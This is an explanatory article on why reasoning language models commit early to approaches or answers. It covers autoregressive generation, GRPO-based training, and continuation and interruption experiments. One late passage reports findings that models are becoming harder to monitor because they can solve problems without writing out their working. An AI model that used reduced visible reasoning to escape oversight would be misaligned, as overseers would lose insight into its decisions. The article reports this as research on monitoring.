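# Why autoregressive training and reinforcement learning favor premature commitment in reasoning

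## What is premature commitment, and how are reasoning models trained?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers have trained many recent ones, usually called reasoning models, to write out their working, or reasoning trace, before they answer a question. Premature commitment is a common fault in which the model settles on an approach or an answer before the reasoning in the trace justifies it, and does not revise it afterwards. This undercuts the main reason for writing a long trace, which is that it should give the model more chances to find the right answer. According to most of the proposed explanations, the fault comes from how developers train the models.

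### A worked problem

The arithmetic game Countdown gives a small example. The player must reach a target by using each of a few given numbers exactly once. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 with the target 24.

Several openings work. A player who begins with "4 ×" can continue to 4 × 7 = 28 and finish with 28 + 5 − 9, or continue to 4 × 9 = 36 and finish with 36 − 5 − 7. Beginning with "9 −" is riskier. Continuing to 9 − 5 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 7, which can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 4, but continuing to 9 − 7 = 2 leaves 2, 4 and 5, which cannot make 24.

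Suppose a model opens with 9 − 7. It might then persist, in a trace like this:

> 9 − 7 = 2. Now I need 24 from 2, 4 and 5. 4 × 5 = 20, and 20 + 2 = 22. Close. 5 × 2 = 10, and 10 + 4 = 14. What about 4 × 5 + 2 × 2? That is 24. Done.

The answer is wrong, since it uses the 2 twice. From the same opening, the model might instead go back:

> 9 − 7 = 2. Now I need 24 from 2, 4 and 5. 4 × 5 + 2 = 22 and 4 × 5 × 2 = 40, so neither works. Maybe 9 − 7 was a bad start. I'll go back to 4, 5, 7 and 9. 9 − 5 = 4, then 4 × 7 = 28, and 28 − 4 = 24.

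This is backtracking, which means abandoning a step already written and resuming from an earlier point in the same trace. Both traces contain the same bad move and differ only in what comes after it.

Real models do write passages of the second sort. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reproduces one from an intermediate version of its sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The problem was to sum the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, got a fourth-degree equation in x, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation and began again, but with the same squaring step, which shows that a model can announce a fresh start and still repeat its earlier approach, at least at first.

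### Two things with one name

The literature uses "premature commitment", and a number of near-synonyms, for two different faults.

Path lock-in, the kind of premature commitment in the first Countdown trace, occurs when a flawed early approach keeps the model from reaching the right answer. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, call it "Tunnel Vision" and trace it to the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the trace. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) calls it the "Prefix Dominance Trap", a prefix being the part of a trace already written. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most careful definition in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They look for the earliest passage with a wrong assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that substantially restricts the reasoning after it, and they don't count minor arithmetic slips.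 The model may well try to check its work later in the trace, but these checks fail to reach the original error.

In early answer commitment, the model fixes its final answer, rather than its route to that answer, while most of the trace is still unwritten. Readers cannot see this in the text, so researchers test for it by interrupting the trace. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut a finished trace at every tenth of its length, make the model answer several times at each cut, and record how often it gives the full trace's final answer. These frequencies form a confidence trajectory. If it climbs slowly, the reasoning seems to contribute to the answer. If it is high from the beginning, the model had its answer before it wrote the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues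 (2026) instead cut the trace after every sentence to find the one at which the model's confidence jumps most.

Either fault can occur without the other. A model stuck with 2, 4 and 5 can be locked into its path without having settled on an answer. It may try combinations for a thousand tokens, and it will give different guesses if interrupted at different points. Conversely, a model may find 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 immediately, with no bad path constraining it, and then write several paragraphs of exploration that never change its answer. The two faults can also occur together, as when a model takes an early wrong guess to be correct and builds the rest of the trace around it.

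An early commitment to a correct answer does not reduce accuracy, though it may waste computation and may mislead a reader who takes the trace for a record of how the model found the answer. Many questions also need little reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly call for recall, and found that the models settled on their final answers early. "Premature" is a poor word for early commitment on such questions. For this reason, Scalena and colleagues exclude problems that the model can solve without a trace, while *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of models that reason about pictures, counts a commitment as premature only if a wrong option ranks first by the midpoint of the trace and stays first to the end. These differences in definition matter when comparing rates of premature commitment across studies.

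### Text that the model cannot erase

Nearly all the models in question produce text by autoregressive generation. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. In symbols, for a question x and an output of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token and adds only that token to the prefix. Suppose that after "9 −", the token "5" has a 60 percent probability and "7" has 30 percent. If the software draws "7", the prefix becomes "9 − 7", and the model generates everything afterwards from that prefix, even though "5" was more likely.

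The model also cannot delete what it has written. It can reject an earlier step only by writing more text, as in the second Countdown trace. "9 − 7 = 2" remains in the prefix along with the sentence that rejects it, and both are inputs to every later prediction. A person working on paper can cross out a line and stop looking at it.

Suppose a model opens well 70 percent of the time and reaches the correct answer in 80 percent of those cases. When it opens badly, it recovers 20 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Better openings or better recovery would raise that rate, so an explanation of path lock-in must account for why training leaves openings or recovery weak.

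Autoregressive generation does not by itself force a model to commit prematurely. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences. That includes a distribution in which every bad opening is promptly retracted. A sufficiently expressive next-token predictor could therefore represent a perfect backtracker, though ordinary training may not produce one.

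### How developers train a reasoning model

Training usually runs through pretraining, then imitation of example solutions, then reinforcement learning.

In pretraining the model learns to predict a very large body of text. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) this came to 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger. The method is teacher forcing: at every position the model sees the true preceding text, never its own output, and has to predict the true next token. The quantity that training minimises, the next-token loss, is

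L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where x is whatever text comes first and the y's are the true tokens after it. Each term is a penalty for surprise. If the text reads "9 − 5 = 4" and the model gives the "4" a probability of 0.5, the penalty with natural logarithms is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. Suppose the model would have preferred "3". It pays the penalty, and then at the next position it sees "9 − 5 = 4" all the same. It does not have to carry on from its own error.

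Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a smaller, better chosen set of examples. For reasoning models, these are problems with full worked traces, usually written by another model. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the common arrangement, a form of distillation in which a smaller model learns to reproduce both the traces and the answers of a large reasoning model, called the teacher. The Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, learned at this stage from about 2.3 million traces by two teachers, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They then learned from pairs of better and worse responses before reinforcement learning began.

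In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from solutions it writes itself rather than from text written by others. An automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer, and training makes the accepted solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what to write next. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and for using the required format, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning. It made 16 attempts at each question, each limited to 32,768 tokens at the start of training.

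Some models vary this order. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning because its developers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats as two runs of the same pipeline. In *DeepSeek-V4*, separate specialist models each go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The final model learns from more than ten of them by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own traces and learns to match the teachers' probabilities at every token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also uses both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation after pretraining.

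### How the reward reaches the tokens

A widely used algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It grades each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r₈, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Take eight attempts at the Countdown problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Two are correct. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. A correct attempt then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other splits give other values:

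| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The algorithm therefore pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions among the algorithm's biases. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers discarded questions that the model already answered too reliably to learn from.

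In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, the trace that opened with 9 − 7, went back and reached 24 gets +1.73 for both its bad opening and its retraction. The trace that persisted gets −0.58 for both the sound step 4 × 5 = 20 and the illegal ending. Training therefore needs many samples to identify which tokens helped.

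*DeepSeekMath* also shows that SFT and GRPO are similar: both change the log-probabilities of tokens in some text, with each change scaled by a coefficient. SFT uses a fixed set of examples and a coefficient of 1. GRPO uses text the model generates and a coefficient that depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. GRPO also limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version.

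### Measuring spread and success

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. For options with probabilities pᵢ, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. A model that picks among four openings with equal probability has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. If it picks one of them 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, entropy falls to about 0.17. Low entropy is fine where only one continuation is right, but at an opening with several good continuations, it means the model rarely tries most of them.

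Two common measures of success are pass@1, the chance that one sampled solution is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, a model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

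When averaged over many problems, pass@1 and pass@64 can rank two models differently. Suppose one model solves every problem in a set 30 percent of the time, and another always solves 40 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher pass@1, 0.40 against 0.30, but with 64 attempts per problem the first solves practically all of them and the second still solves 40 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, but we can't tell from that increase alone whether the model could also solve a wider range of problems given many attempts.

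### Four proposed causes

Researchers have suggested four ways in which this training could produce premature commitment. Teacher forcing shows the model only correct prefixes, so the model may never learn how to continue from its own mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. Teacher forcing may also teach the first decision badly, because the later tokens of a worked solution are easy to predict from the earlier ones, while the opening is hard to predict. A model that has learned to continue text may also tend to stay consistent with whatever the context already contains, including errors, which is called consistency pressure. Finally, RLVR rewards single correct attempts, so it may favour one confident path over checking and revising. It may also make alternative approaches less probable until the policy's choices have little variety, which researchers call entropy collapse.

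## How often do reasoning models commit early, and does it cost accuracy?

Researchers have not agreed on how often reasoning models commit prematurely. They test for path lock-in by making a model continue from the opening of a failed attempt, and for early answer commitment by stopping a reasoning trace partway and making the model answer immediately. The continuation tests suggest that a bad opening lowers the accuracy of small and medium-sized open models by roughly 20 percentage points on competition problems they can sometimes solve. With the interruption tests, researchers have found early answers in most of the models studied, but many of those answers are correct, so it is much less clear that they do any harm.

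### Continuing from a failed opening

The continuation test has four steps.

1. The researchers sample many solutions to a problem and pick out some that ended in a wrong answer.
2. They keep only the opening of each, for example its first 400 tokens or its first 15 percent.
3. They give the model the problem together with this prefix, as if the model had just written it, and let it continue to an answer. They do this several times per prefix.
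4. They compare the share of correct answers with the share the model gets when it starts from nothing.

Wen and colleagues ran the test on the 2024 AIME problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Alibaba Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from R1. They used prefixes of 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens, with 16 continuations each. Accuracy fell as the prefix grew, which they interpreted as lock-in. But accuracy had to fall eventually, because a prefix that contains the entire failed trace leaves the model with its wrong answer, so only the speed of the fall is informative. A comparison with equally long prefixes from correct traces would help judge that speed, but Wen and colleagues do not describe one.

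They also compared one long trace with a majority vote over several independent ones, using the same total number of tokens. The single trace soon stopped improving with more tokens, and the vote did better. Lock-in would explain this, but so would chance errors at any point in a trace, since voting averages those out too.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* describes a better-controlled version. For each model, the researchers sampled 32 solutions to every 2024 AIME problem and chose ten problems that the model solved only some of the time. They then kept the first 15 percent of one failed trace per problem and generated 16 continuations from it. Accuracy dropped by nearly 20 points in every model they tried. These were distilled Qwen models and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba.

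In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both correct and incorrect openings. They took four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem from AIME 2024 and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, kept the first 15 percent of each, and generated eight continuations. Incorrect openings lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, with the largest drop on AIME in a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, and correct openings raised it by up to 20.2 points. When they varied the prefix length, the effect was clear by 15 percent of the trace and had levelled off by 35 percent, which is why their training method concentrates on the opening tokens.

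### What a 20-point drop means

A drop of this size is easy to over-read. Take again the model that opens well 70 percent of the time, succeeds in 80 percent of cases after a good opening and 20 percent after a bad one, and so solves 62 percent overall. Of every 100 attempts, 38 fail, 14 of them after a good opening and 24 after a bad one. If researchers restart the model from the openings of those 38 failures, it will succeed

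(14 × 0.8 + 24 × 0.2) / 38 = 42 percent

of the time, which is 20 points below its usual rate. The drops in these studies are therefore about what one would see in a model that recovers from one bad opening in five. The example also shows that the test understates the cost of an opening that really is bad. More than a third of the failed attempts had opened perfectly well and gone wrong later, and these dilute the result. The difference between a good and a bad opening in this example is 60 points.

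The same reasoning works in general. Let v be the model's chance of success from a given opening, and let p be the average of v over all the openings it writes. An opening turns up among the failures in proportion to 1 − v, so the average chance of success from the openings of failed attempts is

p − Var(v) / (1 − p),

where Var(v) is the variance of v. For successful attempts it is p + Var(v) / p. Both the drop and the rise thus depend on one quantity, which is how much openings differ in promise. Sun and colleagues' gains from correct openings are a useful check on their losses from incorrect ones, but they are hardly separate evidence. Nor can the test tell us why openings differ so much. The model may recover badly from poor ones, or a good one may simply contain the hard part of the solution.

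Researchers have also tried to help models recover from a bad opening. Sun and colleagues added "wait" and "however" after the failed prefixes to prompt the model to reconsider, which recovered at most 9.2 points. But these words give no hint of what is wrong or what to try instead. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* gives the model much more help by running several attempts in parallel. At intervals, each attempt summarises its approach and findings in at most 256 tokens and receives some of the others' summaries. This reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's loss after a bad opening from 19.88 points to 7.81.

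So the model could often leave a bad path once its context contained an alternative, which suggests that its difficulty was partly in producing one. Some of the improvement may be more general, because sharing notes also raised the same model's ordinary AIME 2024 score from 64.47 to as much as 77.29 percent. Having an alternative seems to matter more than announcing a change of mind. With shared notes, QwQ-32B scored higher even though it wrote 16.4 percent fewer of the "aha" phrases that researchers count as self-correction.

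### Bad openings or hard problems?

Failed traces come disproportionately from hard problems, which can make a model appear locked in when it isn't. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, and its openings have no effect on accuracy. Ten attempts at each yield one failure on the easy problem and nine on the hard one. Continuing from those ten failed openings gives an average accuracy of (1 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 18 percent, compared with 50 percent when the model starts each problem afresh. The 32-point gap arises entirely because nine of the ten failed openings come from the hard problem.

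*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* avoids this by comparing results on the same ten problems and taking one failed opening from each. The sample is so small that a single problem can move the average by up to ten points, although the similar drops across models make a fluke less likely. Sun and colleagues avoid the same issue by drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect openings from each problem. Wen and colleagues' zero-token prefix may also avoid it, provided that every problem carries the same weight at every prefix length, but they do not explain their weighting.

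A cleaner solution is to insert the mistake deliberately. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) did this with *TopoBench*, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which, for example, the player must link numbered islands with bridges or place monsters so that given numbers of them are visible through mirrors. They first had a language model label the errors in 750 traces. Then they took the beginnings of correct solutions, inserted an error of a chosen type, and let a model continue. An early wrong path lowered accuracy by about 11 points on the bridge and monster puzzles. Puzzle difficulty cannot explain the drop, since only the inserted error differs.

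Their results also show that the most common errors in traces are not necessarily the most harmful. Repeating the same line of reasoning was among the most frequent patterns, but inserting it had no measurable effect. Forgetting a rule of the puzzle appeared in only 2 to 7 percent of traces, yet did about as much harm as premature commitment. Maniparambil and colleagues also changed the prompt to encourage planning and backtracking, but accuracy did not meaningfully improve, much as "wait" and "however" had helped little with mathematics.

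### Recovery by a stronger model

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bad prefix prevents any model from recovering, or only the model that wrote it. They passed partial traces between open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters, usually from a weaker model to a stronger one. They cut the weaker model's trace at 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, kept the cases where that model gave a wrong answer when forced to answer at the cut, and had the stronger model continue from there.

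On GPQA Diamond, when the stronger model took over 20 percent of the way through the weaker model's trace, it reached the right answer in 42.9–68.1 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models. When it took over at 80 percent, that share fell to 25.5–50.3 percent, and the share of cases in which it ended on the weaker model's wrong answer rose from 15.3–33.2 percent to 30.1–56.8 percent. When it had to answer at the 20 percent mark with no reasoning of its own, it was right in only 20.8–34.1 percent of cases. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a much larger set of multiple-choice questions.

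These recovery rates count against the idea that autoregressive models cannot recover from a flawed prefix. But the rates are less impressive than they look, because a weaker model that answers wrongly after 20 percent of its trace may not have made a mistake yet. Some of these traces would have reached the right answer without help. The continuation tests described above use traces that did end in failure, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

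Ballon and colleagues showed that a long prefix is not harmful in itself, at least when the model must answer at once. When they replaced each trace with an equally long string of random tokens and forced an answer, accuracy stayed within about four points of its level with no trace. The content of the prefix did affect accuracy. Traces from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points, while the model's own traces raised it by 18.1 to 33.1 points.

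### Forcing an early answer

Interruption tests check whether a model has settled on an answer before it finishes reasoning. Gai and colleagues force the model to answer at eleven checkpoints along the trace and record how often the answers at each checkpoint match its final one. These match rates form the confidence trajectory.

To sort traces into two groups, they compute the Spearman rank correlation between these numbers and their positions. It is 1 if confidence rises at every step and near 0 if confidence has no trend. A trace scoring below 0.4 counts as prematurely confident. A trace in which the model gives its final answer in 95 to 100 percent of tries at every checkpoint would usually score below 0.4, while one that climbs steadily from 10 to 100 percent would score above it.

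The statistic can mislead because it uses only the order of the values. Confidence that rises from 95 to 100 percent in ten small steps scores a perfect 1, even though the model had settled on its answer from the beginning. Confidence that fluctuates around 10 percent until the last checkpoint and then jumps to 100 scores 0.25 on average, so the trace will often count as premature even though the model settled late. Gai and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that gives more weight to early confidence. The two measures classified more than 87 percent of traces the same way and led to the same conclusion, so these cases probably do not explain the result.

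They then had OpenAI's o3-mini search each trace for logical flaws such as contradictions, unsupported claims and misread questions. The traces came from two open models with 32 billion parameters each.

| Questions | Flaws per trace, premature confidence | Flaws per trace, gradual confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
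| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The differences are all in the same direction, but only the one for CSQA is large. Common-sense questions are also where a model is most likely to have the right answer before it starts reasoning and then write a careless justification for it. On graduate science questions, where one would expect the reasoning to matter more, premature confidence is only weakly related to the number of flaws.

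The link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning also appears among correct answers, so it isn't entirely due to wrong answers having worse reasoning. Among correct CSQA answers, with a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.4, o3-mini found flaws in 12.5 percent of the prematurely confident traces and 3.7 percent of the others. But a flawed trace can still reach a correct answer. On MuSR, 67.2 percent of the correctly answered questions had at least one flaw in the trace. These figures are evidence about the quality of the written reasoning, not about how much premature confidence lowers accuracy.

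They also rely on o3-mini's judgement, which seems questionable in Gai and colleagues' example. The question asked which idea James might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour option D, then answered A, and its forced answers had agreed with A at least 92 percent of the time throughout. Gai and colleagues class this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning. But if James likes D, then D is the wrong answer, and choosing another option is consistent with the reasoning.

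### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence where a model's confidence rises most. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, worked on competition-style mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one jump.

The position of the jump varied mainly with the model. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The traces still contained checks and doubts after the jump, but these passages hardly changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs. When they cut the trace at the jump and changed 20 percent of the numbers before it, the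 answer stayed the same in 61 percent.

An early boundary is not necessarily premature. The text before it clearly contributed to the answer, since damaging that text changed the answer. In many traces, the model also held one or more other answers with some confidence before the boundary and then dropped them. These traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. Long traces are supposed to allow this kind of revision. Gemma 4's low figures could mean that it commits too early, or that it commits at a reasonable point and then writes four times as much as it needs to.

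Scalena and colleagues removed problems that the model could answer without a trace, and kept only traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This filter makes sense for finding out when useful reasoning ends, but it favours traces that lead towards the correct answer. We can therefore learn little from the boundary positions about models that settle early on a wrong answer.

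A forced answer may also be a poor guide to the answer the model would have reached. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forced answers with free continuations from the same prefixes. They stopped Qwen3-32B after a tenth of its trace on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On 70 percent of the problems, at least three quarters of the free continuations reached the correct answer, but the forced answer was correct on only 34 percent. When asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model gave 50 when forced and the correct −50 in all eight free continuations.

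A low value early in a confidence trajectory may therefore mean only that the model cannot yet state an answer it will almost certainly reach. A high value is harder to explain away. Wang and Zhu say that the model "knows" the answer before it can say it, but their data do not require that interpretation either. Qwen3-32B solved 82 percent of these problems in a single ordinary attempt, so when most continuations from an early prefix succeed, this may show only that the model can solve the problem.

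### When an early answer does no harm

Models can lose little accuracy when they stop early, which is part of the case for regarding early commitment as mostly harmless. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the commitment boundary from the model's internal activity and ended the reasoning there. They report saving up to 55 percent of the trace with negligible loss of accuracy, but their detailed results vary by benchmark. On MATH-500, a cautious setting kept 98 percent of the full accuracy and saved 26 percent of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent while saving only 6 percent of the tokens.

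Even if stopping a model early leaves its accuracy unchanged, this does not show whether early commitment lowers accuracy. Suppose a model settles on a wrong answer early and then generates 2,000 more tokens without correcting it. Stopping it early would not lower accuracy, because the remaining text was never going to change the answer. An unchanged score shows that the rest of the trace is useless, which could be because the model was right all along or because its checks no longer affected its answer. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the traces that end in wrong answers separately.

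Better support for the harmless view comes from evidence that models can find some answers quickly. Wang and Zhu found that the point at which most continuations succeed moves from 13 percent of the trace on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 63 percent on the hardest, as we would expect if the models write more than they need on easy problems. Models also differ in how much they need to write. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, including the need to write out working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while the best earlier models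 could only manage problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra's confidence on such a problem would presumably be high from the first checkpoint, and its answer would be right. The trace would still look prematurely confident by Gai and colleagues' measure. So as models improve, interruption tests will flag more answers that are early only relative to the written text.

Some evidence suggests that further reasoning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ballon and colleagues found that on 7 to 11 percent of GPQA Diamond questions, models answered correctly with no reasoning trace but incorrectly after the full trace. Wang and Zhu raised accuracy on a set of programming tasks from 64.6 to 78.2 percent by stopping the reasoning early and taking the most common answer among the continuations, though some of that gain may come from the voting.

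But a model can also commit early and confidently to a wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B one question in 210 runs: should I walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there. The model recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six. Turning on its reasoning mode barely helped. In one trace, the model touched on where the car was, which decides the question, but then moved on.

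Jo first thought that reasoning helped, because fewer of the reasoning runs recommended walking. But many of those runs had hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before giving an answer, and the difference disappeared with a limit of 4,096. This result covers only one question and one small model, and a model that misunderstood the question would behave in much the same way. Still, it shows that an answer can be early, stable and wrong, and that a longer trace may not correct it.

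### Early warning signs in token probabilities

If a model locks itself into a wrong path early, the beginning of the trace might predict failure better than the whole trace. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 23 combinations of model and test set. They measured the model's uncertainty at every token, for instance by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. They then averaged these measures over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and trained a simple classifier on the averages to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

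In 14 combinations, some early window predicted failure better than the full trace did. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, the full trace predicted failure about as well as any early window, or better. By this count, committed failure is common but far from universal, and the same model can show it on one test and not on another. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, showed it on MATH-500 but not on primary-school arithmetic problems.

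The evidence for this count is thin. The early windows beat the full trace by an average of 0.013, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Thoria and colleagues report that the early window predicted better in all 14 committed cases (p = 0.00006), but they had classified those cases as committed because the early window predicted better. Choosing the best of several windows also favours the early part of the trace. And early uncertainty might predict failure simply because hard questions make a model uncertain from the first line, even if it never commits to a wrong approach.

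### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these results come from open models that are small by the standards of 2026. Wen and colleagues tested lock-in on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* covers models of up to 32 billion, and the largest drop that Sun and colleagues report is for a model of 14 billion. Ballon and colleagues, and Wang and Zhu, test models of up to 120 billion, the size of OpenAI's open model. Thoria and colleagues include two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only to observe their token probabilities. Researchers use open models largely because anyone can insert a chosen opening into their traces, while the companies behind closed models control what outsiders can see and alter.

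Applying a 20-point penalty to GPT-6 Astra or its competitors would be rash, because the available results conflict even on whether size helps. Ballon and colleagues found that the strongest models recovered best from other models' partial traces, while Gai and colleagues found that larger pretrained models were more prone to premature confidence, even before any reinforcement learning.

In the lock-in tests, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B both lost nearly 20 points from a bad opening. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek made the distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on R1's traces, with no reinforcement learning stage. A model can evidently acquire path lock-in without going through RLVR itself, although the distilled models may have learned some of it from R1, which did go through RLVR.

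## Does training on correct text leave a model unable to recover from its own mistakes?

Training on correct text probably makes recovery harder but does not rule it out. Imitation learning theory shows that small errors need not grow with the length of a trace, at least when the model can reproduce its teacher's behaviour. Small models trained on the traces of much larger ones may not be able to do this, and they do improve when their training includes their own text. It is less clear that they improve by learning to repair mistakes.

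### Practice on the wrong prefixes

The mismatch called exposure bias is a difference between two sums. Write s for a prefix and ℓ(s) for the model's error in predicting the next token after s, compared with an ideal predictor. Teacher forcing minimises

L_train = Σₜ E[ℓ(sₜ)], with sₜ drawn from the training text,

while the quality of what the model writes depends on

L_use = Σₜ E[ℓ(sₜ)], with sₜ drawn from the model's own output.

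If every Countdown solution in the training set starts with a good first step, no prefix containing "9 − 7 = 2" enters the first sum, and training can reach a very low loss regardless of what the model would write after such a prefix. If the model opens with 9 − 7 in a tenth of its own attempts, those prefixes account for a tenth of the second sum.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made this argument about an older kind of network and proposed a remedy. For each token in training, they chose at random whether to show the model the true previous token or its own guess. The model saw mostly true tokens at first and more of its own guesses later. In a photo-captioning test, this raised a standard score from 89.5 to 92.1. But substituting random words for the model's guesses also raised it, to 90.9, so about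 half of the gain may have come from noise of any kind. When the model saw only its own guesses throughout training, the score fell to 49.7.

One weakness of the method is that the target stays the same when the prefix changes. If the training text reads "9 − 5 = 4" and the model's guess replaces the 5 with a 7, the model is still trained to predict "= 4", which makes the equation false. Training a model on its own mistakes helps only if the target fits the mistake, and later methods differ mainly in where they get that target.

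### What the compounding formula leaves out

A popular argument for the unreliability of autoregressive models is that their errors compound. If a model makes an error at each token with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

For 10,000 tokens it is almost 1. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun among those who have suspected that growing errors are a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

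The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance that a trace contains an error, and a trace with an error in it can still end in the right answer. To get from one to the other, we have to assume that no error is ever repaired. Suppose instead that a trace on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, and that a trace on the wrong track gets back with probability 0.05. The share of traces on the right track then settles at

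0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 83 percent,

and it stays there whether the trace has 200 tokens or 20,000. If the repair probability is only 0.001, the share eventually falls to 9 percent. Length matters much less than the ratio of repairs to errors.

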